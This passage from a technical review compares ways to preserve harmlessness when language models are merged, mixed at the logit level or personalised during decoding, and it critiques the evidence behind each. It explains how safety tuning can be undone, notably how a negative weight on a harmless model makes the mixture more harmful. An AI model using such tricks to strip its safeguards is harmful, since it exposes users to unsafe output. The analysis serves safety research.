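Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way. If ρ is below a threshold τ, the rule replaces U with αU + (1 − α)S, where S is the same layer's update in a separate safe model. The other layers keep U. Djuhera and colleagues trained the safe model on up to 2,500 harmful prompts paired with safe answers. Their best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, with α at 0.7 or 0.8. With these settings, the rule changed 28 of the 64 adapter layers in Llama 2, 29 of 64 in Llama 3.1, and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models.

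They tuned four chat models on GSM8K and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, then compared several repairs. The table averages their results over the eight combinations of model and task:

| Model | Task accuracy | Harmful answers, DirectHarm |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60.7% | 12.2% |
| After tuning | 70.3% | 23.2% |
| RESTA | 62.4% | 13.4% |
| Adding the aligned model | 67.0% | 14.1% |
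| SafeMERGE | 71.0% | 8.9% |

SafeMERGE was the only one of these repairs that kept the whole gain in accuracy. The "adding" row is Djuhera and colleagues' version of Farn and colleagues' rule. Its formula adds half of the aligned model's weights instead of interpolating, so the row may not be a fair test of the original rule.

In all eight cases, the repaired model gave more harmful answers than the safe model alone. The gain in safety therefore depends on how safe that model is. The researchers also appear to have chosen the safe model and the thresholds using the same harmful prompts as in the final comparison, so the 8.9% figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

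An update that undoes alignment training can score as high on this test as one that strengthens it, because reversing the sign of U also reverses CU and leaves ρ unchanged. Suppose a layer has two weights and alignment training moved only the first. Then ρ is the absolute value of the update's first number divided by the update's length. The updates (4, 3) and (−4, 3) both score 0.8 and pass a threshold of 0.7, although they move the first weight in opposite directions. The good results may mean that tuning on harmless data rarely reverses alignment so directly, but the test would not detect such a reversal if it happened.

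### Giving safety and skills separate weights

LED-Merging tries to stop components from overwriting one another's changes. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, start with a base model, several models tuned from it, and a small set of questions and answers for each component's task. The rule has three steps:

1. Score every weight in the base model and in the tuned model by its size times the gradient of the loss on the task's questions. A high score means that removing the weight would hurt performance on them.
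2. For each component, keep only the weights that score near the top in both models.
3. Drop any weight selected for more than one component, so that it keeps its base value.

The merge multiplies each component's changes to its remaining weights by a scaling factor and adds them to the base model. If the safety component needs weights 1, 2 and 3 and the mathematics component needs 3 and 4, the merge takes the safety changes to 1 and 2 and the mathematics change to 4, and leaves weight 3 as it was in the base model.

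Ma and colleagues measured harm as the share of HarmBench requests, a standard set of harmful ones, on which an attack succeeded, and mathematics by accuracy on GSM8K. A plain weighted sum of the updates serves as the comparison:

| Models merged | Measure | Assistant alone | Mathematics model alone | Weighted sum | LED-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (assistant, mathematics, code) | Harm | 21.5% | 42.0% | 32.0% | 20.8% |
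| | Mathematics | 81.1% | 79.0% | 13.1% | 52.4% |
| Mistral 7B (assistant, mathematics) | Harm | 54.8% | 46.0% | 55.8% | 16.0% |
| | Mathematics | 50.2% | 75.4% | 60.9% | 50.3% |
| Llama 2 13B (assistant, mathematics, code) | Harm | 28.3% | 45.8% | 35.0% | 4.0% |
| | Mathematics | 52.2% | 64.2% | 61.6% | 46.4% |

Harm fell sharply, and the Mistral merge was much safer than either of its components. But the abstract's claim that the method preserves 95% of usefulness doesn't fit these figures. The Llama 3 merge kept only 66% of the mathematics model's score and did worse than the assistant. The Mistral merge was no better at mathematics than the assistant. Without the third step, that merge scored 72.9% at mathematics but complied with 63.0% of the harmful requests.

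Ma and colleagues warn that a merged model can look safe because it has stopped following instructions, so they leave out the safety scores of some competing methods. A milder form of this problem could explain some of LED-Merging's own safety improvement, since its merged models also lost skills.

### Penalising movement in sensitive directions

Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, propose AlignMerge, which treats merging as an optimisation problem. The inputs are an aligned model, several components, a set of safety prompts, and a score for how well aligned a model is. The rule looks for the total change δ to the aligned model's weights that minimises

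distance to the components + λ₁ × movement in alignment-sensitive directions + λ₂ × (shortfall in alignment score)².

It measures sensitivity with the Fisher information, which describes how much a small change in the weights alters the output probabilities. It treats directions with high Fisher information on the safety prompts as alignment-sensitive.

Suppose the components' average update moves the model by 1 in a direction that affects alignment, where the distance term has a coefficient of 1 and the penalty a coefficient of 4. With λ₁ = 1, and ignoring the alignment score, the rule chooses the merged model's movement δ to minimise (δ − 1)² + 4δ². The minimum is at δ = 0.2, so the merge removes four-fifths of the movement. In a direction that doesn't affect alignment, the penalty is zero and the merged model moves the full distance.

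The alignment score measures how clearly a model's internal activations separate safe from unsafe behaviour. In Roy and colleagues' example, the aligned model scores 0.90 and the minimum for a merge is 95% of that, or 0.855. A merge that scores 0.84 incurs a penalty of 0.015², or 0.000225. They call this an alignment budget, but the optimiser can accept the penalty in exchange for a closer fit to the components. On Llama 3 8B, they report budget violations of 3.2% for AlignMerge and 27.6% for simple averaging.

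In the same comparison, AlignMerge had a toxicity rate of 8.3%, against 22.7% for simple averaging, 6.1% for a model tuned specifically for safety and 24.1% for the more helpful of the two task experts. AlignMerge scored 81.5 for helpfulness, and that expert scored 82.2. Across four other model families, AlignMerge's toxicity rate averaged 8.9%, against 23.4% for simple averaging. Leaving out either safety term raised AlignMerge's toxicity rate on Llama to about 14%.

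AlignMerge also beat the methods labelled SafeMerge and MergeAlign, which had toxicity rates of 11.8% and 10.5%. However, Roy and colleagues credit MergeAlign to Hammoud and colleagues and describe it as a search for coefficients using synthetic safety data. That is not Thakkar and colleagues' rule, so the MergeAlign result may be weak evidence about adding alignment updates in full.

### When each user chooses the weights

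For a service like Ines's, the best argument for these rules is that they can take harmlessness out of the user's control. In an ordinary soup with a safety component, every increase in the weight on brevity leaves less for safety. With a fixed safety update s, the merge becomes

reference model + w₁ × brevity update + w₂ × friendliness update + s,

and Ines can set w₁ and w₂ however she likes without reducing s. The developer computes s once and applies it with a simple addition. Thakkar and colleagues' merges took three to four minutes on one GPU, so a service could build them on demand.

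But a fixed safety update, like a fixed harmlessness penalty, may lower harm too little for some mixtures. In the earlier toxic-gas example, both components gave out the instructions 1.8% of the time, but their equal soup did so 79% of the time. Suppose a safety update lowers the logit of the instructions by 4 in every mixture. The components' rates fall to about 0.03% and the equal soup's to 6.3%, which is still well over the 2% limit. A developer who tested only the repaired components would miss this. Keeping every mixture under 2% would take a logit reduction of about 5.2.

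The rules differ in how much work they need for each new set of preference weights:

| Rule | Computed once | Computed for each set of weights |
|---|---|---|
| RESTA | Harmful update | Nothing, if α is fixed |
| MergeAlign | Alignment update | Nothing |
| Mixing the aligned model back in | Nothing | λ, if chosen for each user |
| SafeMERGE | Safe model and V | The layer test on the soup |
| LED-Merging | Scores and selected weights | Scaling factors |
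| AlignMerge | Sensitive directions | Alignment score and its penalty |

With SafeMERGE, the developer has to test each user's soup, because updates that pass separately can fail once averaged. In the two-weight layer, the updates (4, 3) and (−2, 1.5) both score 0.8 and pass, but their average, (1, 2.25), scores 0.41 and fails. The test can run without a GPU, but the best threshold varied between models and might vary between mixtures too.

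LED-Merging is appealing for personalisation because a user's preference weights could scale the changes for brevity and friendliness without affecting those reserved for safety. But if the developer trained every component under the same harm budget, the components may all have learned to refuse through the same model weights. If the second step selected those weights for several components, the third would reset them to their base values and erase what the components had learned. Starting from a reference model that already refuses harmful requests would reduce this risk.

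AlignMerge gives better-aligned components more weight whatever the user prefers, which conflicts with personalisation. A developer could use Ines's weights instead. Without the alignment score, the solution is an average of updates that the developer has already shrunk in the sensitive directions, so each user's merge takes little computation. But the developer would have to recompute the score for each merge, because it depends on the merged result.

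Mixing the aligned model back in is the easiest rule to apply to any soup, but λ shrinks the whole update, so Ines's replies become less brief and friendly as well as less harmful.

There is little evidence across a range of weights. Farn and colleagues varied λ, and Djuhera and colleagues varied α on two models, where a larger share of the safe model reduced harm but somewhat worsened task performance. Ma and colleagues found that harm on Mistral ranged from 7.75% to over 25%, depending on how many weights each component could keep. All these experiments test the tradeoff between a skill and safety. Ines's service would instead keep a safety update fixed while varying the balance between two personal preferences, which none of them tested.

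None of these rules guarantees a maximum rate of harm. They reduce the rate of harmful answers that a classifier detects on a set of prompts, and even the best results leave some. MergeAlign's medicine model scores 99.7% on BeaverTails, which still means about ten unsafe answers. A service with a 0.1% limit on unsafe answers would have to reject it. Each new mixture would still need as many tests as before, though a safer one is more likely to pass.

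## Combining the next-token predictions of several models

Unlike merging, logit mixing keeps the component models separate and combines their predictions for each token. This takes more memory and computation, but makes it possible to calculate exactly what the combination does at each step. Averaging weights requires models with the same architecture and starting weights, whereas logit mixing only requires them to use the same set of tokens.

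### Multi-objective decoding, step by step

Shi and colleagues call their version of logit mixing multi-objective decoding. The developer tunes one model for each objective, starting from the same reference model and using the same KL coefficient β. When a user supplies preference weights, the program writes the answer as follows:

1. It gives every component the prompt and the text so far, and collects the probability that each component assigns to every possible next token.
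2. For each token, it raises each component's probability to the power of that component's preference weight and multiplies the results.
3. It appends the token with the largest product and starts again, until the end token comes up.

Suppose Ines weights the two models equally and the answer could begin with "Use" or "Sure". The brevity model gives these words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and the friendliness model gives them 0.2 and 0.6. The products are √(0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.32 for "Use" and √(0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.24 for "Sure", so the answer begins with "Use".

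The justification starts from the fact that, for ideal components, log-averaging the probabilities of whole responses gives exactly the model that tuning on the weighted reward would have given. Computing that model's probabilities requires a sum over every possible response. Shi and colleagues avoid the sum by looking only for the best response, because dividing by the sum doesn't change which response ranks highest.

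They also prove that this response is the one the reference model is most likely to give among all responses with at least as much weighted reward. In the proof, the product for a response is, up to a constant, its reference probability times the exponential of its weighted reward over β. If another response had at least as much reward and a higher reference probability, its product would be larger, and the program would have chosen it instead.

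The reward level in this theorem is the chosen response's score. Nobody sets it in advance, so a developer can't use it as a harm budget.

Finding the largest product would still mean comparing every possible response, so as a shortcut the program picks the best next token each time and never goes back. Suppose both models open with X 60% of the time and with Y 40% of the time. After Y, both always give the same ending. After X, one model gives ending A 90% of the time and ending B 10% of the time, and the other does the reverse. The response that starts with Y has a product of 0.40, and the best one that starts with X has 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18. The program opens with X because it compares 0.60 with 0.40 before it reaches the endings.

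Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may degrade the results. Their algorithm can keep several unfinished responses at once, which would reduce the problem, but they kept only one in their experiments.

### Always taking the top token

Always choosing the most likely token, known as greedy decoding, also changes what happens to harm. Suppose two models can give only three answers, each one token long:

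| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Equal-weight product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmless) | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| B (harmless) | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.03 |
| H (harmful) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.10 |

Each model stays within a 10% limit on harm when its answers are sampled. Under greedy decoding, each model gives only harmless answers. When the two models are mixed with equal weights, the most likely answer is the harmful one, H, so greedy decoding gives H to every user with those weights. The same happens at any weight on model 1 between about 0.32 and 0.68.

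Greedy decoding can hide harm just as easily. If H had a probability of 0.02 in both models, greedy decoding from the mixture would never produce it, but sampling from the same mixture would produce it about a quarter of the time. Passing a harm test with greedy decoding therefore doesn't show that a service that uses sampling is safe.

### What the error bound covers

Real components are not ideal, so Shi and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the imperfections cost. Suppose that, for every response, each component's log-probability is within L of the ideal component's. Suppose also that neither the real nor the ideal components are further than C from the reference model, measured by the KL divergence of each component from the reference model's own responses. Then the log-average of the real components falls short of the best achievable result by at most

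2 · e^C · L,

where the result is the weighted reward divided by β, minus the divergence from the reference model.

The condition on L is hard to meet because it covers whole responses. If a component's log-probabilities are off by 0.01 in the same direction at every token, the log-probability of a 200-token response is off by 2, and with C = 1 the bound is about 11. The bound also applies to the log-average over whole responses, so it doesn't cover the greedy token-by-token procedure that the program runs.

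The bound doesn't include harm. In the three-answer example that raised harm from 9% to 32%, we can treat both components as ideal for their own rewards, which makes both L and the shortfall zero. The mixture is then the best possible model for the user's weighted reward, but it still gives the harmful answer more than three times as often as the budget allows.

The proof also gives a bound on harm with one more step. The shortfall equals the KL divergence, D, of the real mixture from the ideal one. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions with a divergence of D differ by at most √(D/2) in the probability of any event, so the real mixture's harm rate can exceed the ideal mixture's by at most √(D/2). To guarantee an excess of no more than one percentage point, D must be at most 0.0002, and with C = 1 the components' log-probabilities must be within 0.00004 of ideal for every response. No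 training run comes close to that. Even then, the bound would compare the real mixture's harm rate with the ideal mixture's, while the developer wanted to compare it with the budget.

Shi and colleagues also tested components whose training they had deliberately stopped early, on a task that scored helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. With the usual KL penalty, the mixture averaged 59.5 against 59.0 for the best component. With one of the alternative penalties, the mixture did worse than the best component, averaging 56.0 against 57.2. Mixing was still usually better than merging in these tests.

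The method needs some penalty on moving away from the reference model. Without one, an ideal component puts all its probability on the response its reward model scores highest. A mixture of two such components cannot identify a third response that both reward models would score well, because neither component's probabilities contain that information. Shi and colleagues prove that no combining rule can avoid this problem.

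### Harmlessness on the Llama 2 models

The soups of helpful, harmless and humorous Llama 2 7B models mostly scored below the weighted average of their components for harmlessness. Shi and colleagues ran logit mixing on the same three models with the same ten sets of weights. Higher is better in every column:

| Weights (helpful, harmless, humorous) | Harmlessness, average of components | Harmlessness, mixing | Harmlessness, soup | Helpfulness, mixing | Helpfulness, soup |
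|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.16 | 0.86 | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| ⅓ each | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | −0.28 | −0.26 | −0.55 | 0.99 | 1.34 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.71 | −0.84 | −0.92 | 1.60 | 1.73 |

Nine of the ten mixtures scored above the weighted average for harmlessness, compared with three of the ten soups. At every setting, the mixture was more harmless but less helpful than the soup, so with the same weights, mixing seems to shift the balance towards harmlessness.

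The paper's abstract reports a 12.8% improvement over merging. That figure comes from the setting with equal weights, where the combined score was 0.44 for mixing and 0.39 for the soup. Mixing had the higher combined score in seven of the ten settings. The soup scored higher in the other three, all of which gave helpfulness a weight of 0.4 or more.

These numbers are encouraging for harmlessness, but the reward model that scored the answers is the one Shi and colleagues used to tune the harmless component, so the score may miss harms that this reward model overlooks. Also, no mixture was as harmless as the harmless component on its own.

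In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues tuned one Alpaca-7B model on BeaverTails data about which of two answers was better, and another on data about which was safer. They then compared mixing with merging on 200 prompts over a range of weights. Mixing generally gave a better range of trade-offs with all four penalties they tested for moving away from the reference model. Retraining a model for each set of weights did slightly better than mixing, but it could use only one of those penalties.

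Later comparisons have kept this design. *LLMdoctor* (2026), which proposes another decoding method, uses multi-objective decoding as a baseline, again combining one model tuned for helpfulness with one tuned for harmlessness. These experiments measure how well the weights control the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, but they can't show whether two models that each meet a harm budget still meet it when mixed.

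### Three Tülu models and a toxicity test

The most striking safety result comes from a mixture of three larger and quite different models. CodeTülu-2-7B writes code, Tülu-2-HH-13B had safety tuning, and Tülu-2-Ultra-13B had tuning for general answer quality. On Toxigen, a test of how often a model produces toxic text, they scored 5, 0 and 1.1, where lower is better. On a coding test they scored 41.7, 26.2 and 27.4, where higher is better. Shi and colleagues tried three sets of weights, which they say they did not pick carefully:

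| Weights (code, safety, general) | Toxigen, average of components | Toxigen, mixture | Coding, average of components | Coding, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 31.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 3.2 | 0.63 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 3.9 | 0.58 | 38.0 | 45.1 |

Picking one model at random to write each answer would give the weighted average of the models' toxicity. All three mixtures were far less toxic than that, even when the code model had three-quarters of the weight.

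This is not strictly inherited exclusion, in which a response that one component rules out never appears in the mixture. The safety model scored zero, but that means only that its toxic responses never ranked highest, and the model still gave them tiny, nonzero probabilities. If it had excluded them, any positive weight on it would have brought the mixture's score to zero, but the mixtures that gave it a weight of 0.1 scored 0.63 and 0.58.

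A soft veto is a better explanation, in which a small weight on a cautious model can tip doubtful cases but can't stop a confident model. Suppose the next token could be either toxic or harmless. The code model gives the toxic token a probability of 0.6, the safety model gives it 0.001 and the general model gives it 0.1. With respective weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the weighted log-odds add up to −0.72, so the harmless token is more likely. If the code model had given the toxic token 0.9, the sum would be +0.63 and the toxic token would be more likely. Shi and colleagues didn't test this explanation, though it would predict a large drop that stops short of zero.

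A different combining rule would let a cautious component block harmful answers much more strongly. Shi and colleagues derive a rule for each kind of penalty used in tuning, and one of these replaces the geometric mean with a weighted harmonic mean, which the smallest number dominates. For example, a cautious component might give a harmful answer a probability of one in a million while another component gives it one half. If the cautious component has a weight of 0.1 and only one other answer is available, the geometric mean produces the harmful answer 20% of the time, compared with 0.002% for the harmonic mean. The harmonic rule is optimal for the user's reward only if the developer tuned the components with the matching penalty. A user can still remove the cautious component's protection by setting its weight to zero.

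The Tülu result provides little evidence about combining models that share a harmful tendency, because one of the models had almost none. The theory also doesn't cover this result, because its derivation assumes that the components were tuned from one reference model, while the models here have 7 and 13 billion parameters and were trained with different methods.

With equal weights, the mixture scored 22.0 on coding, well below the worst of its three components, in the same experiment that reduced toxicity almost to zero. A mixture's safety may therefore fall outside the range of its components.

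### Weights that a user can set

Nothing in the formula stops a weight from being negative, as long as the weights sum to one. Shi and colleagues tried this with the two Alpaca models from the BeaverTails experiment:

| Weights (helpful, harmless) | 1, 0 | 2, −1 | 3, −2 | 4, −3 | 5, −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness score | −8.26 | −11.96 | −13.47 | −13.78 | −14.88 |
| Helpfulness score | 7.28 | 7.45 | 8.59 | 8.68 | 7.49 |

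The harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88 as the weight went from 0 to −4, and more than half of that fall came with the first step. A negative weight divides by the harmless model's probabilities, so responses that this model avoids become more likely. Tuning a model to be harmless teaches it which responses are harmful, and the formula can use that knowledge to produce them as well as to avoid them. Soups stopped writing meaningful answers once the weights reached 3 and −2, whereas the mixture kept writing them. Shi and colleagues point out that an attacker wouldn't need to train an unsafe model.

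A user-set weight on a harmlessness ingredient is therefore a preference and becomes a constraint only if the service limits its range. Banning negative weights isn't enough, because a weight of zero already gives −8.26.

A minimum weight for the harmless model helps more, but it doesn't determine the amount of harm either. In the Llama 2 experiment, the harmless model had a weight of 0.1 in two of the mixtures. The mixture that gave the humorous model 0.8 scored 0.48 for harmlessness, and the one that gave the helpful model 0.8 scored −0.84. The protection from a weight of 0.1 therefore depends on how the remaining weight is divided among the other models. A developer who wants a minimum weight to enforce a budget has to find and test the worst mixture it allows.

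Under a common constraint, where every component has the same harmlessness penalty, users have less power to remove it. Weights of 5 and −4 leave the penalty at full strength, because 5λ − 4λ = λ. But they also multiply the first reward by five, so a penalty that was large enough for the original reward may be far too small for the scaled one.

### Mixing an aligned model with its reference

Decoding-time realignment combines only two models, an aligned model and its reference model. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduces it as a way to find the best KL coefficient β without training a new model for each value. Like logit mixing, the method averages the two models' scores for the next token, with weight a on the aligned model and 1 − a on the reference model.

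For ideal models, we know exactly what this does. The aligned model's probability for a response is the reference probability times e^(r/β), rescaled. Raising that to the power a, and the reference probability to the power 1 − a, gives

reference probability × e^(a·r/β), rescaled,

which is the ideal model for a KL coefficient of β/a. With a = ½, the result is the model that the developer would have got by training with a KL coefficient twice as large. At a = 0 it is the reference model, and a can also go above 1, which strengthens the alignment beyond what training produced.

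Mixing in the reference model weakens alignment by a known amount. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer half the time, and alignment lowers the logit of that answer by 4, which reduces the rate to 1.8%. If the aligned model has weight a = 0.75 in the mixture, the rate is 4.7%. It rises to 12% at a = 0.5 and 27% at a = 0.25. If the developer tuned the model on reward minus a harmlessness penalty, the average of that combined score can only fall as a decreases.

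Harm on its own can rise or fall as we mix in more of the reference model. Ines's brevity model, tuned on reward alone, gave the harmful answer more often than the reference model did, so mixing the reference model back in would make it safer. Harm can also peak between the two models. In the three-answer example, where mixing raised harm from 9% to 32%, we can treat model 1 as the reference model and model 2 as the aligned one. Both models then meet the 10% limit, but the halfway mix exceeds it.

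The same algebra applies to several aligned models at once. Liu and colleagues show that when the weights on the aligned models don't sum to one, the reference model's weight makes up the difference. If Ines's weights on the brevity and friendliness models were 0.3 each, the reference model would have a weight of 0.4, and a harmlessness penalty shared by both aligned models would apply at only 60% of its strength. A service that didn't rescale weights like these to sum to one would weaken its own safety tuning, even if no user asked for that.

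In practice, Liu and colleagues also combine the models token by token, so they compared the results with retrained models. On summaries of Reddit posts, with *a* between 0.5 and 10, a judge model rated the combined and retrained models about equally well. A second measure, whether the models preferred the same summaries as people did, showed a gap between them that widened as *a* increased.

Their evidence on harm is a single illustration with Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. Asked how to make a fake credit card, it gave a plan at a = 0. At a = 1/6 it disapproved but offered a general overview, and at a = 1 it advised against the idea. At a = 10 it still refused, but its text was becoming incoherent, so a developer can't raise a indefinitely to gain safety.

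Zephyr's scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, stayed close to their peak at a = 0.5, and Liu and colleagues suggest this setting because it may preserve mathematical skill. When they retrained the model at the corresponding KL coefficient, it scored 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original. But MT-Bench doesn't test refusals, so a developer who chose a by that score alone could halve the strength of the safety tuning and see almost no difference in the score.

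### Decoders that protect the worst-off objective

If users can't be trusted to give harmlessness enough weight, the decoder could choose the weights itself. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) proposes a decoder that tries to improve whichever objective is doing worst. It uses a single reference model, plus a value function for each objective that predicts the finished response's reward from an unfinished one.

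At each step, the program samples 16 continuations of 16 tokens each and scores them on every objective. It then searches for the weights that make the achievable result as low as possible, which gives the most weight to the objective doing worst. The program appends the continuation that scores highest under those weights. A strength setting controls how concentrated the weights are, from nearly equal at low strength to almost entirely on one objective at high strength.

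Son and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each prompt, they took the lower of a response's two scores and checked whether it beat the lower score of the unmodified model's response. GPT-4o judged the answers:

| Method | Share of prompts won |
|---|---|
| Worst-off decoder | 59.1% |
| Model trained to imitate that decoder | 57.9% |
| Same decoder with equal, fixed weights | 57.6% |
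| Best model tuned on both rewards | 54.6% |

The gain over fixed weights is 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error if the judge scored about 1,024 prompts, as in the other tests. The advantage was clearer on the reward models' scores, and both soups and multi-objective decoding did worse than the decoder with equal weights. In a second test with five objectives, other methods sacrificed safety, and the worst-off decoder improved it most. The decoder takes about ten times as long per token as the unmodified model.

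This stops users from switching harmlessness off, but it doesn't impose a harm budget. The rule protects harmlessness only while its score is the lowest. Suppose a response is on course for a harmlessness reward of 2 and a helpfulness reward of 0.5. The decoder will prioritise helpfulness, and it may let harmlessness fall to 1 even if the developer considers anything under 1.5 unsafe. Subtracting 2 from every harmlessness score would reverse the priority without changing which answers are safer. In both of the tests above, harmlessness or safety happened to have the lowest score. The decoder also ignores the user's preference weights, so Ines would get balanced answers whether or not she wanted them. The decoder's worst score fell as Son and colleagues added objectives, up to ten.

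Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, keep the user's weights and try to reduce the computation needed to run many models. They first merge several models into a base model suited to the user's weights, then merge the value models for the different objectives into a single guide, which adjusts the base model's next-token scores. They checked that linear mode connectivity holds for value models, which supports averaging them. The design has a safety drawback, because once a harmlessness value model has been averaged into the guide, the program no longer has a separate estimate of harm to compare with a limit.

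Researchers have also started to report results for the users a method serves worst. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), which concerns training rather than decoding, scores each method at the preference weights where it does worst. One of its three pairs of objectives is helpfulness and harmlessness. A worst-case score is a better test of a personalised service than an average over users. But the score is still the weighted sum of both rewards, so a method can score well for a user who puts 0.9 on helpfulness while giving that user harmful answers. A safety test would instead report the highest harm rate at any weights the service allows.

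## Adding a harmlessness cost to a personal reward during decoding

A service can also personalise a single model by adding a score for the user's tastes to its next-token predictions. The developer can include a harmlessness cost in the same score, but recent personalisation systems mostly leave it out.

### Personal signals without a harm term

*Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) learns a user's tastes from 50 to 100 pairs of answers in which the user preferred one. It starts from about 40 attributes, such as concise, empathetic or humorous, and uses an instruction for each, for example "You are a humorous AI assistant." A small language model computes an answer's log-probability under that instruction and under the neutral "You are an AI assistant." The difference is the attribute's reward, so nobody has to train a reward model. An attribute gets a positive weight if the user's preferred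 answers score higher on it than the rejected ones, and a negative weight if they score lower.

During decoding, Drift uses the seven attributes with the largest weights, whatever their sign, and adjusts the main model at every token:

adjusted logits = main model's logits + (1/β) × Σ pᵢ × (small model's logits under instruction i − its logits under the neutral instruction).

Here pᵢ is the user's weight on attribute i, and β was 0.5 in the experiments. With 100 examples for each of several simulated users, Drift's answers beat the unmodified model's in 61% to 63% of comparisons. The next-best method won 55% to 56%. Kim and colleagues measured how well the answers matched preferences but did not measure how harmful they were.

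The main model's logits count in full, so its safety training keeps its original strength, but a personal signal can still outweigh it. Suppose the main model gives a harmful reply a logit 4 below a refusal, so the model complies 1.8% of the time. Ines has a weight of 0.8 on directness, and the small model's instruction to be direct raises the harmful reply by 1.5 relative to the refusal. Drift adds 0.8 × 1.5 / 0.5 = 2.4, which narrows the gap to 1.6 and raises the compliance rate to 17%. The small model's refusals don't help much, because they appear under both instructions and mostly cancel.

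Negative weights carry the same risk here as in logit mixing. One of Drift's attributes describes an assistant that puts principles and rules above everything else. If a user's ratings give this attribute a negative weight, Drift pushes the answer away from whatever the attribute's instruction encourages, which may include refusing.

Kim and colleagues recommend blocking attribute instructions that could lead to harmful content and screening finished answers with a safety classifier.

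*EXACT* puts the personal signal in the prompt instead. For each past comparison, it searches for the three attributes that most increase the model's preference for the answer the user chose. When a new prompt arrives, it finds the most similar past prompt and adds that prompt's attributes to the new one, so it can account for tastes that vary by topic. On a summarising task, the method's answers beat the unmodified model's 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 66% to 69% for Drift.

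The main experiments again cover preferences, not harm. The paper recommends guardrails that apply regardless of personalisation. Adding attributes to the prompt changes the probability of every response even though the weights stay the same, so a safety test of the model without the attributes doesn't cover the model with them. With 42 attributes, there are 11,480 possible sets of three.

*EXACT* groups Drift with an earlier method, PAD (personalized alignment at decoding-time), because both mix the logits of several models to adjust token probabilities and assume that each user has a single set of preferences. Kim and colleagues describe PAD as using reward models for separate qualities to steer a model towards the user's stated wishes. A harmlessness reward would fit into that design, but it would be traded off against the other qualities like any preference, so it would not set a limit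 on harm.

### Finding the multiplier

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), a method from Chittepu and colleagues, replaces the reward r with r − λc, where c is the safety cost, and passes the new score to an existing decoding method. The main task is choosing the multiplier λ so that the average cost meets the harm budget d.

Suppose a model meets the budget, so that d minus its average cost is zero or more. Adding λ times that difference to its objective (average reward minus β times the KL divergence) can only raise the total. The highest total that any model can reach, with or without the budget, is therefore an upper limit on what a model within the budget can achieve. The closed form for tuned models gives this upper limit exactly:

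g(λ) = average over prompts of β log E₀[exp((r − λc)/β)] + λd,

where E₀ is the average over the reference model's responses to a prompt. If some model can get strictly below the budget, the lowest value of g equals the best that a model within the budget can do. The developer therefore has to search over one number, λ, and not over all possible models.

Differentiating the logarithm gives the average of the costs, with each response weighted by exp((r − λc)/β), which is the average cost of the ideal model for r − λc. The slope of g, which the earlier calibration example used, is therefore

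g′(λ) = d − average cost at λ.

The slope increases with λ at a rate equal to the average variance of the cost divided by β, so a binary search can find the λ where the slope is zero.

The developer can estimate the penalised model's average cost without running it. Chittepu and colleagues sample 20 responses from the reference model for each of 2,000 prompts, score them, and reweight them for each value of λ they try. They repeat the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which takes about two minutes, and use the 97.5th percentile of the resulting λ values. Choosing a high λ is cautious because the average cost never rises as λ increases.

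The resampling accounts for chance variation in the sample of prompts, but not for kinds of prompts missing from it. If Ines asks about cleaning products far more often than they come up in the calibration prompts, her average harmlessness cost may exceed the budget.

Chittepu and colleagues also prove that the estimated multiplier approaches the correct one as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but the guarantee is weak for realistic numbers. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1 and the search goes up to λ = 1, the term for having only 20 responses per prompt allows an error of about 345 in an average cost that can't exceed 1. The experiments are better evidence that the calibration works.

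### A budget sweep on a small model

The main test starts from Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, two small open models, after tuning them to follow instructions. The decoding method is best-of-N, which draws N complete responses and returns the one with the highest score, here with N = 20. For Llama, Chittepu and colleagues calibrated a multiplier for each of several budgets:

| Harm budget | Calibrated multiplier | Average cost |
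|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None found | |

The average cost stayed within every budget the method could meet, usually by a little over 0.1. The last rows show the limit of reranking. No penalty can push the cost below that of the least harmful of the 20 responses, so the multiplier rises sharply as the budget nears that cost.

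These budgets don't correspond to a known rate of harmful answers. Chittepu and colleagues say they trained their cost model on rankings, and they don't mention using labels to set a zero point, as Safe RLHF does. An average cost of −4 is therefore better than −3 but may still include many harmful answers. They set the budget at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen because the two starting models had different average costs.

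They then compared methods on 1,024 test prompts, scoring the Llama answers with separate reward and cost models:

- With no penalty, best-of-20 gave highly harmful answers.
- With the calibrated multiplier of 0.6, it had the best balance of the methods that leave the weights unchanged. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a method that trains on preference pairs adjusted for safety, and competitive with it on harmlessness.
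- A multiplier of 2.0 reduced helpfulness for little extra harmlessness.

Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did best overall.

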